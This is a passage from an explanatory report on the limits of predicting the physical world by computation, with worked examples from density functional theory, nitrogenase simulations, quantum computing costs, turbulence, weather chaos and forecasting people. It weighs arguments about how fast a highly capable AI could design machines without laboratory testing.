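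Luise and colleagues judge that the approximations now used in DFT fall short of chemical accuracy across most of chemistry. As a result, they say, computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. Their own functional, Skala, which they trained with deep learning, has an average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole on a broad set of tests. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier would change the predicted rate about a hundredfold. This level of accuracy is enough for the weak claim but not for the strong one.

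### Worst cases and useful cases

Critics of the fast-progress scenarios object, more fundamentally, that no amount of intelligence can reduce a calculation below the minimum number of steps the problem requires, and that for simulating electrons this minimum may be enormous. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (2012), a review of the theory, suggests that the limits of present methods could come from the inherent difficulty of simulating quantum systems rather than from programmers' shortcomings.

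The evidence comes from computer science, which classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size. An ordinary computer can solve problems in the class P in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of their size. It can check a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP that quickly, but may need far longer to find one. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. A quantum computer could quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem, but probably could not always find one quickly. A problem is QMA-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in QMA.

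In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved that computing DFT's universal functional F is QMA-hard. They began with a grid of interacting magnetic spins whose ground-state energy other researchers had already proved QMA-hard to find. They added extra spins and strong local magnetic fields to turn the grid into the Hubbard model, a standard simplified picture of electrons hopping between sites in a crystal. They then showed that real electrons in suitably chosen electric and magnetic fields behave like this model. A fast, accurate formula for F would therefore let an ordinary computer quickly solve every problem in QMA, which includes every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, so even a very advanced AI is unlikely to find such a formula.

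That rules out a single fast method that works for every arrangement of electrons, but it is much weaker evidence about the arrangements engineers care about. The proof needs magnetic fields that vary from site to site to encode the hard problem, and it requires an error that shrinks as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete point out that a fixed accuracy is usually enough and that DFT is highly successful in practice. They also proved that Hartree–Fock, in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP. Chemists still use Hartree–Fock routinely because the molecules they study are seldom the worst cases.

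Defenders of the fast scenarios add that an AI would only need to solve the problems its plan depends on. It could look for designs that are easy to compute, and it could leave margins for error. For example, if the energy needed to break a certain bond varies by 5% with its surroundings, a machine that always applies 10% more than the average will break the bond without an exact calculation. Where theory fails, the AI could look for the answer in published measurements.

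If a material's ground state were so hard to find that no quantum computer could reach it, a real sample cooling in a laboratory probably wouldn't reach it either. The sample would get stuck in some other state, as glass does, and the ground-state energy would be the wrong thing to compute.

These replies are good, but they don't show that the useful cases are easy. Critics point to catalysts for making fertilizer and to materials that would carry electricity without resistance at room temperature. In both, electrons interact strongly, and chemists still rely heavily on trial and error. A margin helps only when the designer knows roughly what will happen. If the designer doesn't know which compound two chemicals will form, there may be no reliable average to add a 10% margin to.

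### A hard case that turned out easier

The best-known test of the dispute is the iron–molybdenum cofactor, or FeMo-co. It is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom inside nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. For years it was researchers' standard example of a problem for future quantum computers. The usual model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals (regions that can each hold two electrons). One earlier attempt to solve it on an ordinary computer had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole.

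In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) brought the estimated error down to about 1.25. They realized that the cluster has many fairly simple competing states rather than one extremely complicated one, so the main difficulty is to rank them. They started from 78,750 candidate arrangements, sorted them with methods that need little computation, and applied more demanding methods to the survivors. For the final energy, they used coupled cluster and a method that stores the wave function in compressed form. The two methods make different kinds of error, and their predictions agreed to within about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. The total energy in the model is so large that chemical accuracy amounts to about one part in 14 million.

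The result depends on extrapolation, for which there is no formal theory. The lowest energy that Zhai and colleagues computed directly with the compressed method was almost 9 kilocalories per mole above their estimate. They calculated that closing the gap with that method would take about 4 billion processor-core hours, compared with the 2.8 million they used. The model also leaves out many electrons and the motion of the surrounding protein, and the energy of the resting cluster is only a first step towards explaining how the enzyme works. Even so, they used insight to achieve what more computing power alone had not, and defenders expect this kind of progress from a self-improving AI.

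In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) rechecked published energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the body. Two of those energies were too high by at least 14 and 20 kilocalories per mole. When Koh and colleagues reran the method that produced them, it could settle on a wrong state and still pass its own test for having finished.

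The errors were caught without laboratory experiments because any trial wave function gives an energy at or above the true one, so a lower result is always closer to the true energy. Two independent programs then gave matching lower values. These checks verified the calculations but did not validate them against the real enzyme.

Koh and colleagues also found that a chemical system's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate. The calculation for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals took about 30 core-days (days of work for one processor core). The calculation for an iron–sulphur cluster with only 36 orbitals took more than 800 core-days and still had not reached chemical accuracy. The number of atoms in a new material is therefore not enough to tell whether a computer can simulate it accurately.

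### What quantum computers would add

A quantum computer could hold the wave function directly. The FeMo-co model needs 152 qubits (the units of quantum memory), while a full table of its possible arrangements would have up to 2¹⁵² entries, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. In phase estimation, the computer starts from an approximate wave function and measures its energy. The probability of measuring the ground-state energy equals the square of the overlap between the starting state and the true ground state.

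Lee and colleagues looked for but did not find evidence for the common claim that this would make quantum computers exponentially faster at chemistry, meaning that their advantage would multiply with each atom added. For FeMo-co, the simple starting states they tried would succeed about once in 10 million attempts. An ordinary computer can prepare a better starting state, but a method good enough for that may also be good enough to find the energy. Zhai and colleagues' simple states, for instance, would make good starting points for a quantum computer, but they had already led to the answer. Lee and colleagues do not rule out smaller speed-ups, which could still be very useful, or an exponential advantage for particular molecules. They considered only ground states, not how molecules change over time.

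The quantum computers of 2026 are far from settling the matter. In May IBM (2026) announced a simulation of protein complexes of up to 12,635 atoms, developed with the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Ordinary computers cut the proteins into fragments, and quantum processors helped simulate some of them, using at most 94 qubits. IBM acknowledged on its Japanese site that the approach does not yet beat the best classical methods. According to the Russian news agency TASS (2026), a team led by Kentaro Yamamoto of Quantinuum used a quantum computer with error correction to compute the energy of a hydrogen molecule. The result was less accurate than chemists need, even though the molecule has only two electrons.

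Estimates of the machine required for FeMo-co vary enormously, because error correction uses many physical qubits to protect each useful one. Koh and colleagues' most detailed estimate, for a trapped-ion computer, is 15.7 million qubits and a run of 1.4 days. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) gives about 440,000 qubits for a large FeMo-co model. The lowest figures come from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Alice & Bob. They estimate 7,462 qubits and 3.3 days for the 76-orbital model, and 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours for a smaller, 54-orbital one.

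Their figures assume "cat qubits", whose design almost eliminates one of the two main types of error, and require the rate of that error to be about 1 in 10¹⁶. At a rate of 1 in 10¹¹, the smaller model would need about 12,000 qubits. Kroell and colleagues use FeMo-co to compare designs, not as proof that a quantum computer would be worth having, since ordinary computers have now estimated its energy.

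Cost may matter as much as feasibility. Koh and colleagues compared the cost of quantum and ordinary computers for seven molecular systems. They assumed that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, the current price of a 36-qubit machine. Ordinary computers were still cheaper for six of the seven systems. The exception was FeMo-co, for which the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated the classical cost. They suggest that chemists also look for a quantum advantage in problems beyond ground-state energies, such as the motion of electrons.

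## The computing power needed to simulate whole machines

The second premise, that a computer can solve the known laws accurately enough with a practical amount of computing power, is much harder to satisfy for a whole device than for a molecule. The FeMo-co cluster has only 18 atoms and is already a hard case for today's computers. A 200-gram turbine blade has about 2×10²⁴ atoms, and its designers want to know what happens to it over hundreds of hours.

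### A budget for simulating every atom

The most direct way to simulate a solid object is molecular dynamics. The computer stores the position and velocity of every atom, works out the force on each one from its neighbours, moves all of them a tiny distance and starts again. The fastest vibrations in a silicon crystal take about 60 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so the steps have to be about one femtosecond long to follow the motion. One simulated second then takes 10¹⁵ steps. Suppose that computing the force on one atom and moving it takes 10⁴ operations per step. One gram of silicon has about 2×10²² atoms, so simulating it for one second takes

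2×10²² × 10¹⁵ × 10⁴ = 2×10⁴¹ operations.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they can perform about 4×10²². World capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the total probably reaches about 10²³ by the end of 2026. All of those chips working together would need about 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe, to simulate the gram of silicon for one second.

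Even that is too favourable, because Epoch counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values, far too few to record where an atom is. Scientific programs mostly use 64-bit numbers. In November 2026, the fastest supercomputer for 64-bit operations was China's LineShine, at 2.198×10¹⁸ operations per second (The Vanguard USA, *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize*, 2026). LineShine would need about 3 million billion years for the same simulation.

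The computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If total capacity kept growing at that rate, the world's chips could do the whole calculation in one year after about 27 years. But the steps would still have to run in order. Each step starts from the positions that the last one produced, so the computer has to take the 10¹⁵ steps in one simulated second one after another. The fastest special-purpose machines need about a microsecond per step, even for small samples. At that speed, one simulated second takes more than 30 years, however many chips share the work, and a 500-hour engine test would take 57 million years.

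The answer would not be very accurate, either. 10⁴ operations is only enough for a fairly simple formula for the forces between atoms, fitted to measurements or to quantum calculations. Computing the forces from the electrons with DFT would take far more operations.

### What physics allows

Today's chips use far more energy per operation than physics requires. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which works out to about 3.5×10⁻¹³ joules per operation. At that rate, the silicon calculation would use 7×10²⁸ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in three minutes.

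The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that part of this cost is unavoidable for an ordinary computer. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 or 1) become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow disorder to vanish, so it has to leave the computer as heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is

E = k_B T ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules, roughly a hundred million times less than an H100 uses per operation. Suppose that each operation erases one bit. The gram of silicon then needs

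2×10⁴¹ × 2.9×10⁻²¹ ≈ 6×10²⁰ joules,

which is about as much energy as humanity uses in a year. Cooling the computer lowers E, but on Earth the refrigerator would use up at least as much energy as the colder computer saved.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing bits, and in 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to restore its memory to the starting state. Molecular dynamics suits this approach unusually well, because Newton's laws also work in reverse and programmers can write the steps so that each can be undone exactly. A reversible computer of this kind has no fixed minimum energy per operation, but it must run slowly to waste little energy, and it needs extra memory or steps. Engineers have built small reversible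 circuits, but no reversible computer that could compete with ordinary chips.

Energy also limits a computer's speed. A physical system with energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that converts all its mass into usable energy by E = mc². It could perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, and would finish simulating the gram of silicon in less than a nanosecond. Its temperature would be about a billion degrees.

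*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a somewhat less fanciful machine that stores its information in atomic nuclei and works in parallel. That would be enough to simulate the gram of silicon in 20 seconds. Simulating a 500-hour test of the 200-gram blade would take more than 200 years, assuming the same number of operations per gram per simulated second.

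Critics therefore cannot argue that the physical limits on computing rule out simulating a machine atom by atom. But these limits give the defenders only weak support, because nobody knows how to build a computer that comes near them, and a forecast of fast progress needs a simulator within years. The better reply is that designers don't need to simulate every atom, since they can work out the temperature of a blade, for example, without knowing where its atoms are.

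### Averages instead of atoms

Coarse-graining means replacing fine detail, such as single atoms, with fewer averaged quantities. Dividing a blade of 25 cubic centimetres into cells a quarter of a millimetre wide gives 1.6 million cells. Each cell stands for more than 10¹⁸ atoms and holds a few numbers, such as temperature and stress. An ordinary desktop computer can solve the heat equation for that many cells in minutes.

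This is safe under two conditions. One is that each region contains enough atoms for the average to be steady, yet is small compared with the distance over which the average changes. Random variations in an average shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of atoms. A cube of silicon one thousandth of a millimetre wide has 5×10¹⁰ atoms, so its average is steady to a few parts in a million. The other condition is that the averages are enough to predict the next averages. Heat in a metal meets it very well:

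heat flow = −κ × (change in temperature per metre),

where κ is the metal's conductivity. A laboratory can measure κ once, and engineers can then use it for every blade made of that alloy.

A crack violates both conditions. In the averaged equations, the stress at a small distance r from the tip of a crack grows as 1/√r, so it becomes infinite at the tip. A real crack advances when individual bonds break, at a scale where average stress is not meaningful. Engineers get around this by measuring a metal's fracture toughness, the level of loading at which a crack starts to run. This works well for one large crack under a steady load, but less well for fatigue, in which cracks start at tiny flaws and grow a little with every flight, so that apparently identical parts can last for very different times.

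Friction poses a similar difficulty. Two polished surfaces touch only at their highest points, often over less than 1% of the apparent contact area, and an oxide layer or a trace of moisture at those points can greatly change the friction force. Wear then changes the points. A simulation that is accurate for the first part a cutting tool makes may be wrong for the thousandth, because the edge has become blunt. In catalysis, a reaction may take place at only a few unusual sites on a surface, so two samples with the same average composition can work at very different speeds.

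A simulator can restore the missing detail where it matters, for example by following single atoms within a few nanometres of a crack's tip and using averages everywhere else. This keeps the number of atoms manageable if the region is very small, but the simulation must still advance in femtosecond steps. The programmer also has to know in advance where the detail will matter. This is often known for cracks, but in a turbulent flow the detail matters almost everywhere.

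### The cost of turbulence

Air flowing over a wing breaks up into eddies, large eddies break up into smaller ones, and the smallest die out as friction within the air turns their motion into heat. Unlike a block of metal, such a flow has no wide gap between the sizes that matter and the sizes that average out. How wide the range of eddies is depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν,

where U is the speed of the flow, L is the size of the object and ν is the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. A section of an airliner's wing 5 metres from front to back, flying at 250 metres per second at cruising height, has a Reynolds number of about 30 million.

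The large eddies pass on energy at a rate of about U³/L per kilogram of air. Viscosity stops the process at eddies of size

η ≈ (ν³L/U³)^(1/4) = L/Re^(3/4),

which for the wing is about a hundredth of a millimetre. In a direct numerical simulation, which computes every eddy, the grid needs about L/η points in each direction. In three dimensions that makes Re^(9/4) points. The air must not cross more than about one grid cell per time step, so following it once past the wing takes about Re^(3/4) steps. Multiplying the two gives a total cost that grows as Re³. Doubling the speed of the aircraft makes the simulation eight times as expensive.

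For the wing, the rule gives about 7×10¹⁶ grid points and 3×10²² updates of a point. At 1,000 operations per update, that is about 3×10²⁵ operations, several million billion times less than for the gram of silicon. LineShine would need five months at its benchmark speed. Flow simulations usually reach only a few per cent of a machine's top speed, because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. By contrast, the chemistry calculation that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, ran at 58.9% of LineShine's peak, according to The Vanguard USA. Memory is a worse obstacle. At 40 bytes per point, the grid would fill almost 3×10¹⁸ bytes, about 500 times the memory of El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer. The simulation would cover only the fiftieth of a second that the air takes to pass the wing.

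The exponents are uncertain for a real surface, where eddies shrink closer to the wall. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (2020) recalculated them for the thin layer of air next to a flat surface. It found that the number of grid points grows as Re^2.05, whereas earlier work had estimated Re^2.64. The total computation grows as Re^2.91, which is close to the simple rule.

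Even the averaged equations for air may leave something out at the smallest scales, because they treat air as a smooth substance and ignore the random motion of its molecules. *Molecular Fluctuations Inhibit Intermittency in Compressible Turbulence* (2025) used about 15,000 hours of processor time, mostly on the American supercomputer Frontier, to add that motion back. The motion weakened intermittency, the tendency of turbulence to produce rare and violent bursts. A wing's total lift probably does not depend on this effect, but a flame might, because burning starts in very small regions.

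### Cheaper methods and their errors

Engineers rarely need every eddy. They could not follow individual eddies for long in any case, because turbulence is chaotic, and what they want is average lift, drag and heating. The cheapest approach averages the equations over time before solving them. Split two components of the velocity into a steady part and a fluctuation, u = ū + u′ and v = v̄ + v′. The average of their product is then

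average of uv = ū v̄ + average of u′v′.

The last term is the effect of the eddies on the average flow, and the averaged equations contain no formula for it. Modellers supply one, with constants fitted to measured flows. The second condition for safe coarse-graining is therefore not met here. The fitted formulas work well when air follows the surface smoothly, as it does over a wing at cruising speed. They are much less reliable when the air breaks away from the surface, which happens near stall, around extended flaps and where the wing meets the body.

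Large-eddy simulation is a compromise. It computes the big eddies, which depend on the shape of the aircraft, and uses a formula for the small ones, which are more alike from one flow to another. Close to the surface even the important eddies are tiny, so engineers must either pay for a very fine grid there or replace that layer with another formula, called a wall model. The difference in cost is very large. This is how much the computation grows when the Reynolds number increases tenfold, using the exponents in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* for the first three methods:

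| Method | What it computes | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | every eddy | about 800-fold |
| Large-eddy, fine grid at the wall | large eddies, and small ones near the wall | about 500-fold |
| Large-eddy with a wall model | large eddies away from the wall | about 14-fold |
| Time-averaged equations | no eddies | small |

Wall models make it practical to simulate whole aircraft, but many are based on the assumption that air near the surface flows smoothly along it. They can therefore misplace the point where the air separates from the surface, which determines when a wing stalls.

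As with the blade, how much such an error matters depends on the decision. An aircraft's stall speed, the lowest speed at which it can fly, is proportional to 1/√C, where C is the wing's maximum lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift its shape can produce. Airliners must approach the runway at no less than 1.23 times their reference stall speed. If a simulation puts C 10% too high, the true stall speed is about 5% above the computed one, and the safety margin falls from 23% to 17%. A designer could tolerate that error when comparing two flap shapes, but an airline could not safely use the simulation to set landing speeds.

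### The largest flow simulations

The grids that computers can handle have grown quickly. *The world's largest turbulence simulations* (2016) described a grid of 10,048 cells in each direction, about a trillion in all, as pushing the limits of any supercomputer. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (2025) reported a simulation with more than one quadrillion (10¹⁵) degrees of freedom, the separate numbers that the computer updates at each step. With five numbers per cell (density, energy and three components of momentum), that is about 200 trillion cells, or 200 times as many as in 2016. If grids keep growing at that pace, they will reach the 7×10¹⁶ points of the wing in about ten years.

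That extrapolation understates the computing power needed, because a finer grid also needs more time steps. A large grid also does not guarantee an accurate answer. The spacecraft simulation did not compute every eddy in the exhaust, and it relied on a new method that smooths out shock waves, the sudden jumps in pressure in a supersonic flow, so that the grid can represent them. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025), which set another record, followed four trillion particles on Frontier, more than 15 times as many as earlier simulations that included gas. But it modelled such a large volume of the universe that each particle represented far more mass than the Sun.

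Still, turbulence looks like the best case for the defenders among the problems in this section. The equations are known, enough computing power to solve them is foreseeable, and an AI that found better algorithms or wall models could make this possible sooner. A direct simulation of a wing could also replace some measurements by supplying the data to which modellers fit formulas that need less computing power. They already use direct simulations of simpler flows this way.

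### What aircraft makers still test

Aircraft design shows roughly how much imperfect flow simulation can reduce physical testing. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981. For the 787, which first flew in 2009, it tested 11, after about 800,000 hours of computing on supercomputers. Boeing had also learned from the aircraft in between, so simulation was not the only cause of the sevenfold reduction. Still, the weak claim predicts a reduction of that size for one kind of test.

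Engineers still use wind tunnels partly because they are fast. Building a model wing takes months, but engineers can then measure hundreds of combinations of speed, angle and flap setting in a day. A large-eddy simulation of just one combination may take a day. For a designer who needs thousands of them, the experiment can cost less. Wind tunnel results can also be inaccurate, because a small model at the same speed has a lower Reynolds number than the real wing, so the air may break away from it at a different angle. Some tunnels use very cold nitrogen under pressure to raise the Reynolds number. With others, engineers have to correct the results by calculation.

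Certification, the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft for passengers, comes closer to testing the strong claim. American and European rules let manufacturers demonstrate much of an aircraft's performance by calculation, if the calculation is based on test results and is as accurate as testing. Test pilots still stall each new type of airliner to measure its stall speeds. They also fly it up to its highest permitted speeds to check for flutter, a vibration in which the air feeds energy into a bending wing until the wing breaks. Makers of a new engine run it through a 150-hour endurance test and normally release a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing will contain the pieces.

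The rules on airframe strength distinguish interpolation from extrapolation, as engineers do when they validate a simulator. A manufacturer may rely on structural analysis alone only for the kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise it must test a real structure under load. The wing must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Airbus had calculated that the A380's wings would, but when it bent the wings of a full-size A380 in February 2006, one broke at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load, 3% short of the requirement. Airbus strengthened the wing, using calculations that it could now correct with the test data, and the A380 was certified that December.

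## Chaos and starting conditions that nobody has measured

The third premise, that the AI system can know the starting state well enough, can fail in two ways. First, a small error in measuring the starting state may grow until the prediction is useless. For example, two nearly identical weather patterns can lead, two weeks later, to a storm in one case and sunshine in the other. By contrast, Airbus could break one A380 wing and apply the result to the next, because two nearly identical wings break at nearly the same load. Second, there may be facts about the starting state that nobody has measured.

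### How fast errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even if the laws contain no randomness. If δ₀ is the error in the measured start, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. The error doubles every 0.69/λ, and stops growing only when the prediction is no better than a guess. A prediction is useful while its error stays within the tolerance, Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

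T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, and the error doubles every day. If the forecast is useful until it is off by 3.2 degrees, it stays useful for five days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add ln(1,000)/λ, or about ten days, where λ is the error's exponential growth rate (0.69 per day here). Another ten days would require temperatures accurate to a ten-millionth of a degree.

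The formula does not include computing power. A faster computer can reduce the model's own errors, and better analysis can get a more accurate starting state from the same measurements, but neither can lower λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

The real figures for weather are similar. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts λ at 0.3 to 0.5 per day in learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. At those rates, making the starting conditions a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by 14 to 23 days.

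### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that even this is too hopeful, because errors in small weather features grow faster than errors in large ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm perhaps an hour, and a low-pressure system several days. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the prediction of eddies twice as large, then of eddies twice as large again.

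In one common kind of turbulence, an eddy's lifetime is proportional to its size to the power ⅔. Halving the size therefore multiplies the lifetime by about 0.63. Suppose an error needs one lifetime to spread to each new size, and the largest eddies have a lifetime τ. Even if the error starts in infinitely small eddies, it spoils the largest after

τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

If τ is five days, the limit is about two weeks. Forecasters who knew every eddy down to a thousandth the size of the largest could extend their forecasts by only three hours by measuring all the smaller ones.

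Meteorologists disagree about whether the atmosphere has such a limit and, if so, how long it is. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his model left out processes that matter in real weather. More complete models give somewhat longer limits. In one, starting conditions measured ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other estimates of the limit are 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

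### What learned weather models add

Vonich and Hakim tried to get past the limit with GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in data on starting states, and they cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. A smaller set of forecasts, fitted over 32 days, stayed useful for 27.5 days.

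Nobody can forecast this way, since the method needs next month's weather as an input. The result would still matter if it proved that some starting state yields month-long forecasts, because a capable enough AI might find that state from today's measurements. But the adjustments may instead have improved the forecasts by cancelling GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day.

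Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer horizon. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. If both adjustments work about equally well, a good fit cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

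Learned models are also poor tools for finding out how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Tiny starting errors grow fastest in physics-based models, as Lorenz argued, but in learned models they grow at the same rate however small they are. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out the small, fast motions of the air. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing the errors they cause.

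Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacked the rapid growth of tiny errors. The version with one-hour steps showed something like that growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of the loss may come from the network's mistakes, which accumulate over 24 times as many steps. Still, the same pattern appeared in a much simpler mathematical system for which they had complete data. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it stayed accurate 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based calculations break down almost at once when run backwards, so the network had learned a smoother and more predictable atmosphere than the real one.

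Newer learned weather models produce many forecasts from one starting point to show the range of possible weather. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of these models on a single starting date. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the forecasts spread apart about as fast as those of a leading physics-based system. At smaller scales, the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth in the differences between forecasts. An AI that used such a model to estimate how long its predictions would stay accurate might overestimate.

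### Hurricane forecasts

Learned models have still improved real forecasts. In August, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) presented a model whose three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's path, strength and size are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The comparison models included the European weather centre's set of physics-based forecasts for path and a detailed American hurricane model for strength. At the pace of the past 20 years, the same improvement would have taken about a decade.

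The model has also done well in live use. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, against 360 for the main American global model, according to preliminary figures in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, the model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storm paths by as much as 30% at five days and roughly matched them on strength. When Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, the center's forecasters followed the DeepMind model, although many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different path, as KSL reported in *Why the National Hurricane Center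 bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias hit the southeastern United States in October as a major storm.

DeepMind's model gained its extra day mainly by making better use of existing kinds of data, so earlier forecasts must have fallen well short of the predictability horizon. Defenders can reasonably expect a smarter AI to find similar room for improvement in other fields. But the model still needs fresh observations for each new forecast, and its predictions can change a great deal from one to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the model's predicted path jumped about at first, even though its average error was the lowest of any model. Every system also still underestimates the peak strength of some storms that strengthen rapidly, according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

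### Facts that nobody has recorded

Even a system that isn't chaotic can be unpredictable until someone measures it. Adding one phosphorus atom for every 50 million silicon atoms makes pure silicon conduct electricity roughly 50,000 times better. An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation for pure silicon is therefore almost useless to an AI predicting how well a particular block conducts, until somebody measures the block's impurities. But one good measurement is enough to predict the block's conductivity for years, whereas measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends a weather forecast by a couple of weeks.

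An AI could infer some unmeasured facts from the traces they leave. If the owner of a safe used a birthday as the six-digit code, for example, an AI may be able to work it out from public records. But a code that the owner picked at random and told nobody could be any of a million, and thinking harder doesn't make any of them more likely than the others.

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee applies the point to war. A Chinese AI planning an invasion of Taiwan could simulate the strait, the ships and the missiles. It would also need to know where Taiwan keeps its troops, whether Taiwan or its allies have weapons unknown to China, how high the soldiers' morale is, and whether American voters would support intervention. Lee argues that an AI cannot deduce such facts from first principles, and China cannot hold practice invasions to collect them. Satellite pictures, budgets and intercepted messages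 would narrow the possibilities, and a better analyst would narrow them further, but a secret weapon that left no trace in these sources would still be a surprise.

### Predicting people

People are the hardest case because they combine both problems. A person's actions depend on memories and moods that nobody has recorded, and a chance remark can change a decision. Lee mentions that Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 20 billion miles in simulation by 2021 but still had trouble following directions from police officers when he wrote. He points out that Waymo would have to simulate an officer's brain to simulate the officer accurately.

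In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued from difficulties like these that more intelligence is of little use past some prediction horizon. Uncertainty builds up as a prediction reaches further ahead, he said, and reducing it takes exponentially more computation. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepted that such limits exist but replied that humans may be nowhere near them.

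Sotala's best evidence is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. In the first year the best volunteers, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Those are about the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of 65% and 57%, respectively. The superforecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, so careful reasoning can sometimes make up for missing facts.

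The tournament asked mostly about yes-or-no events with deadlines, which are much easier to predict than the course of a whole war. Sotala also describes an earlier study by Tetlock, in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Forecasters improve only when they find out how their predictions turned out. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but intelligence analysts may never. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person could study old elections very quickly, but it would still have to wait for the next one to check its predictions.

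People can also react to being predicted. If Taiwan's generals suspect that an AI can predict where they will station their troops, they can choose the locations by tossing a coin.

### Designing around the unpredictable

Inventors rarely need to forecast the way a meteorologist does. The gas around a turbine blade flows chaotically, but the blade's designer needs only the gas's average temperature and some idea of how often it gets much hotter. An AI can estimate both by running a simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions, much as Google DeepMind now computes 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone.

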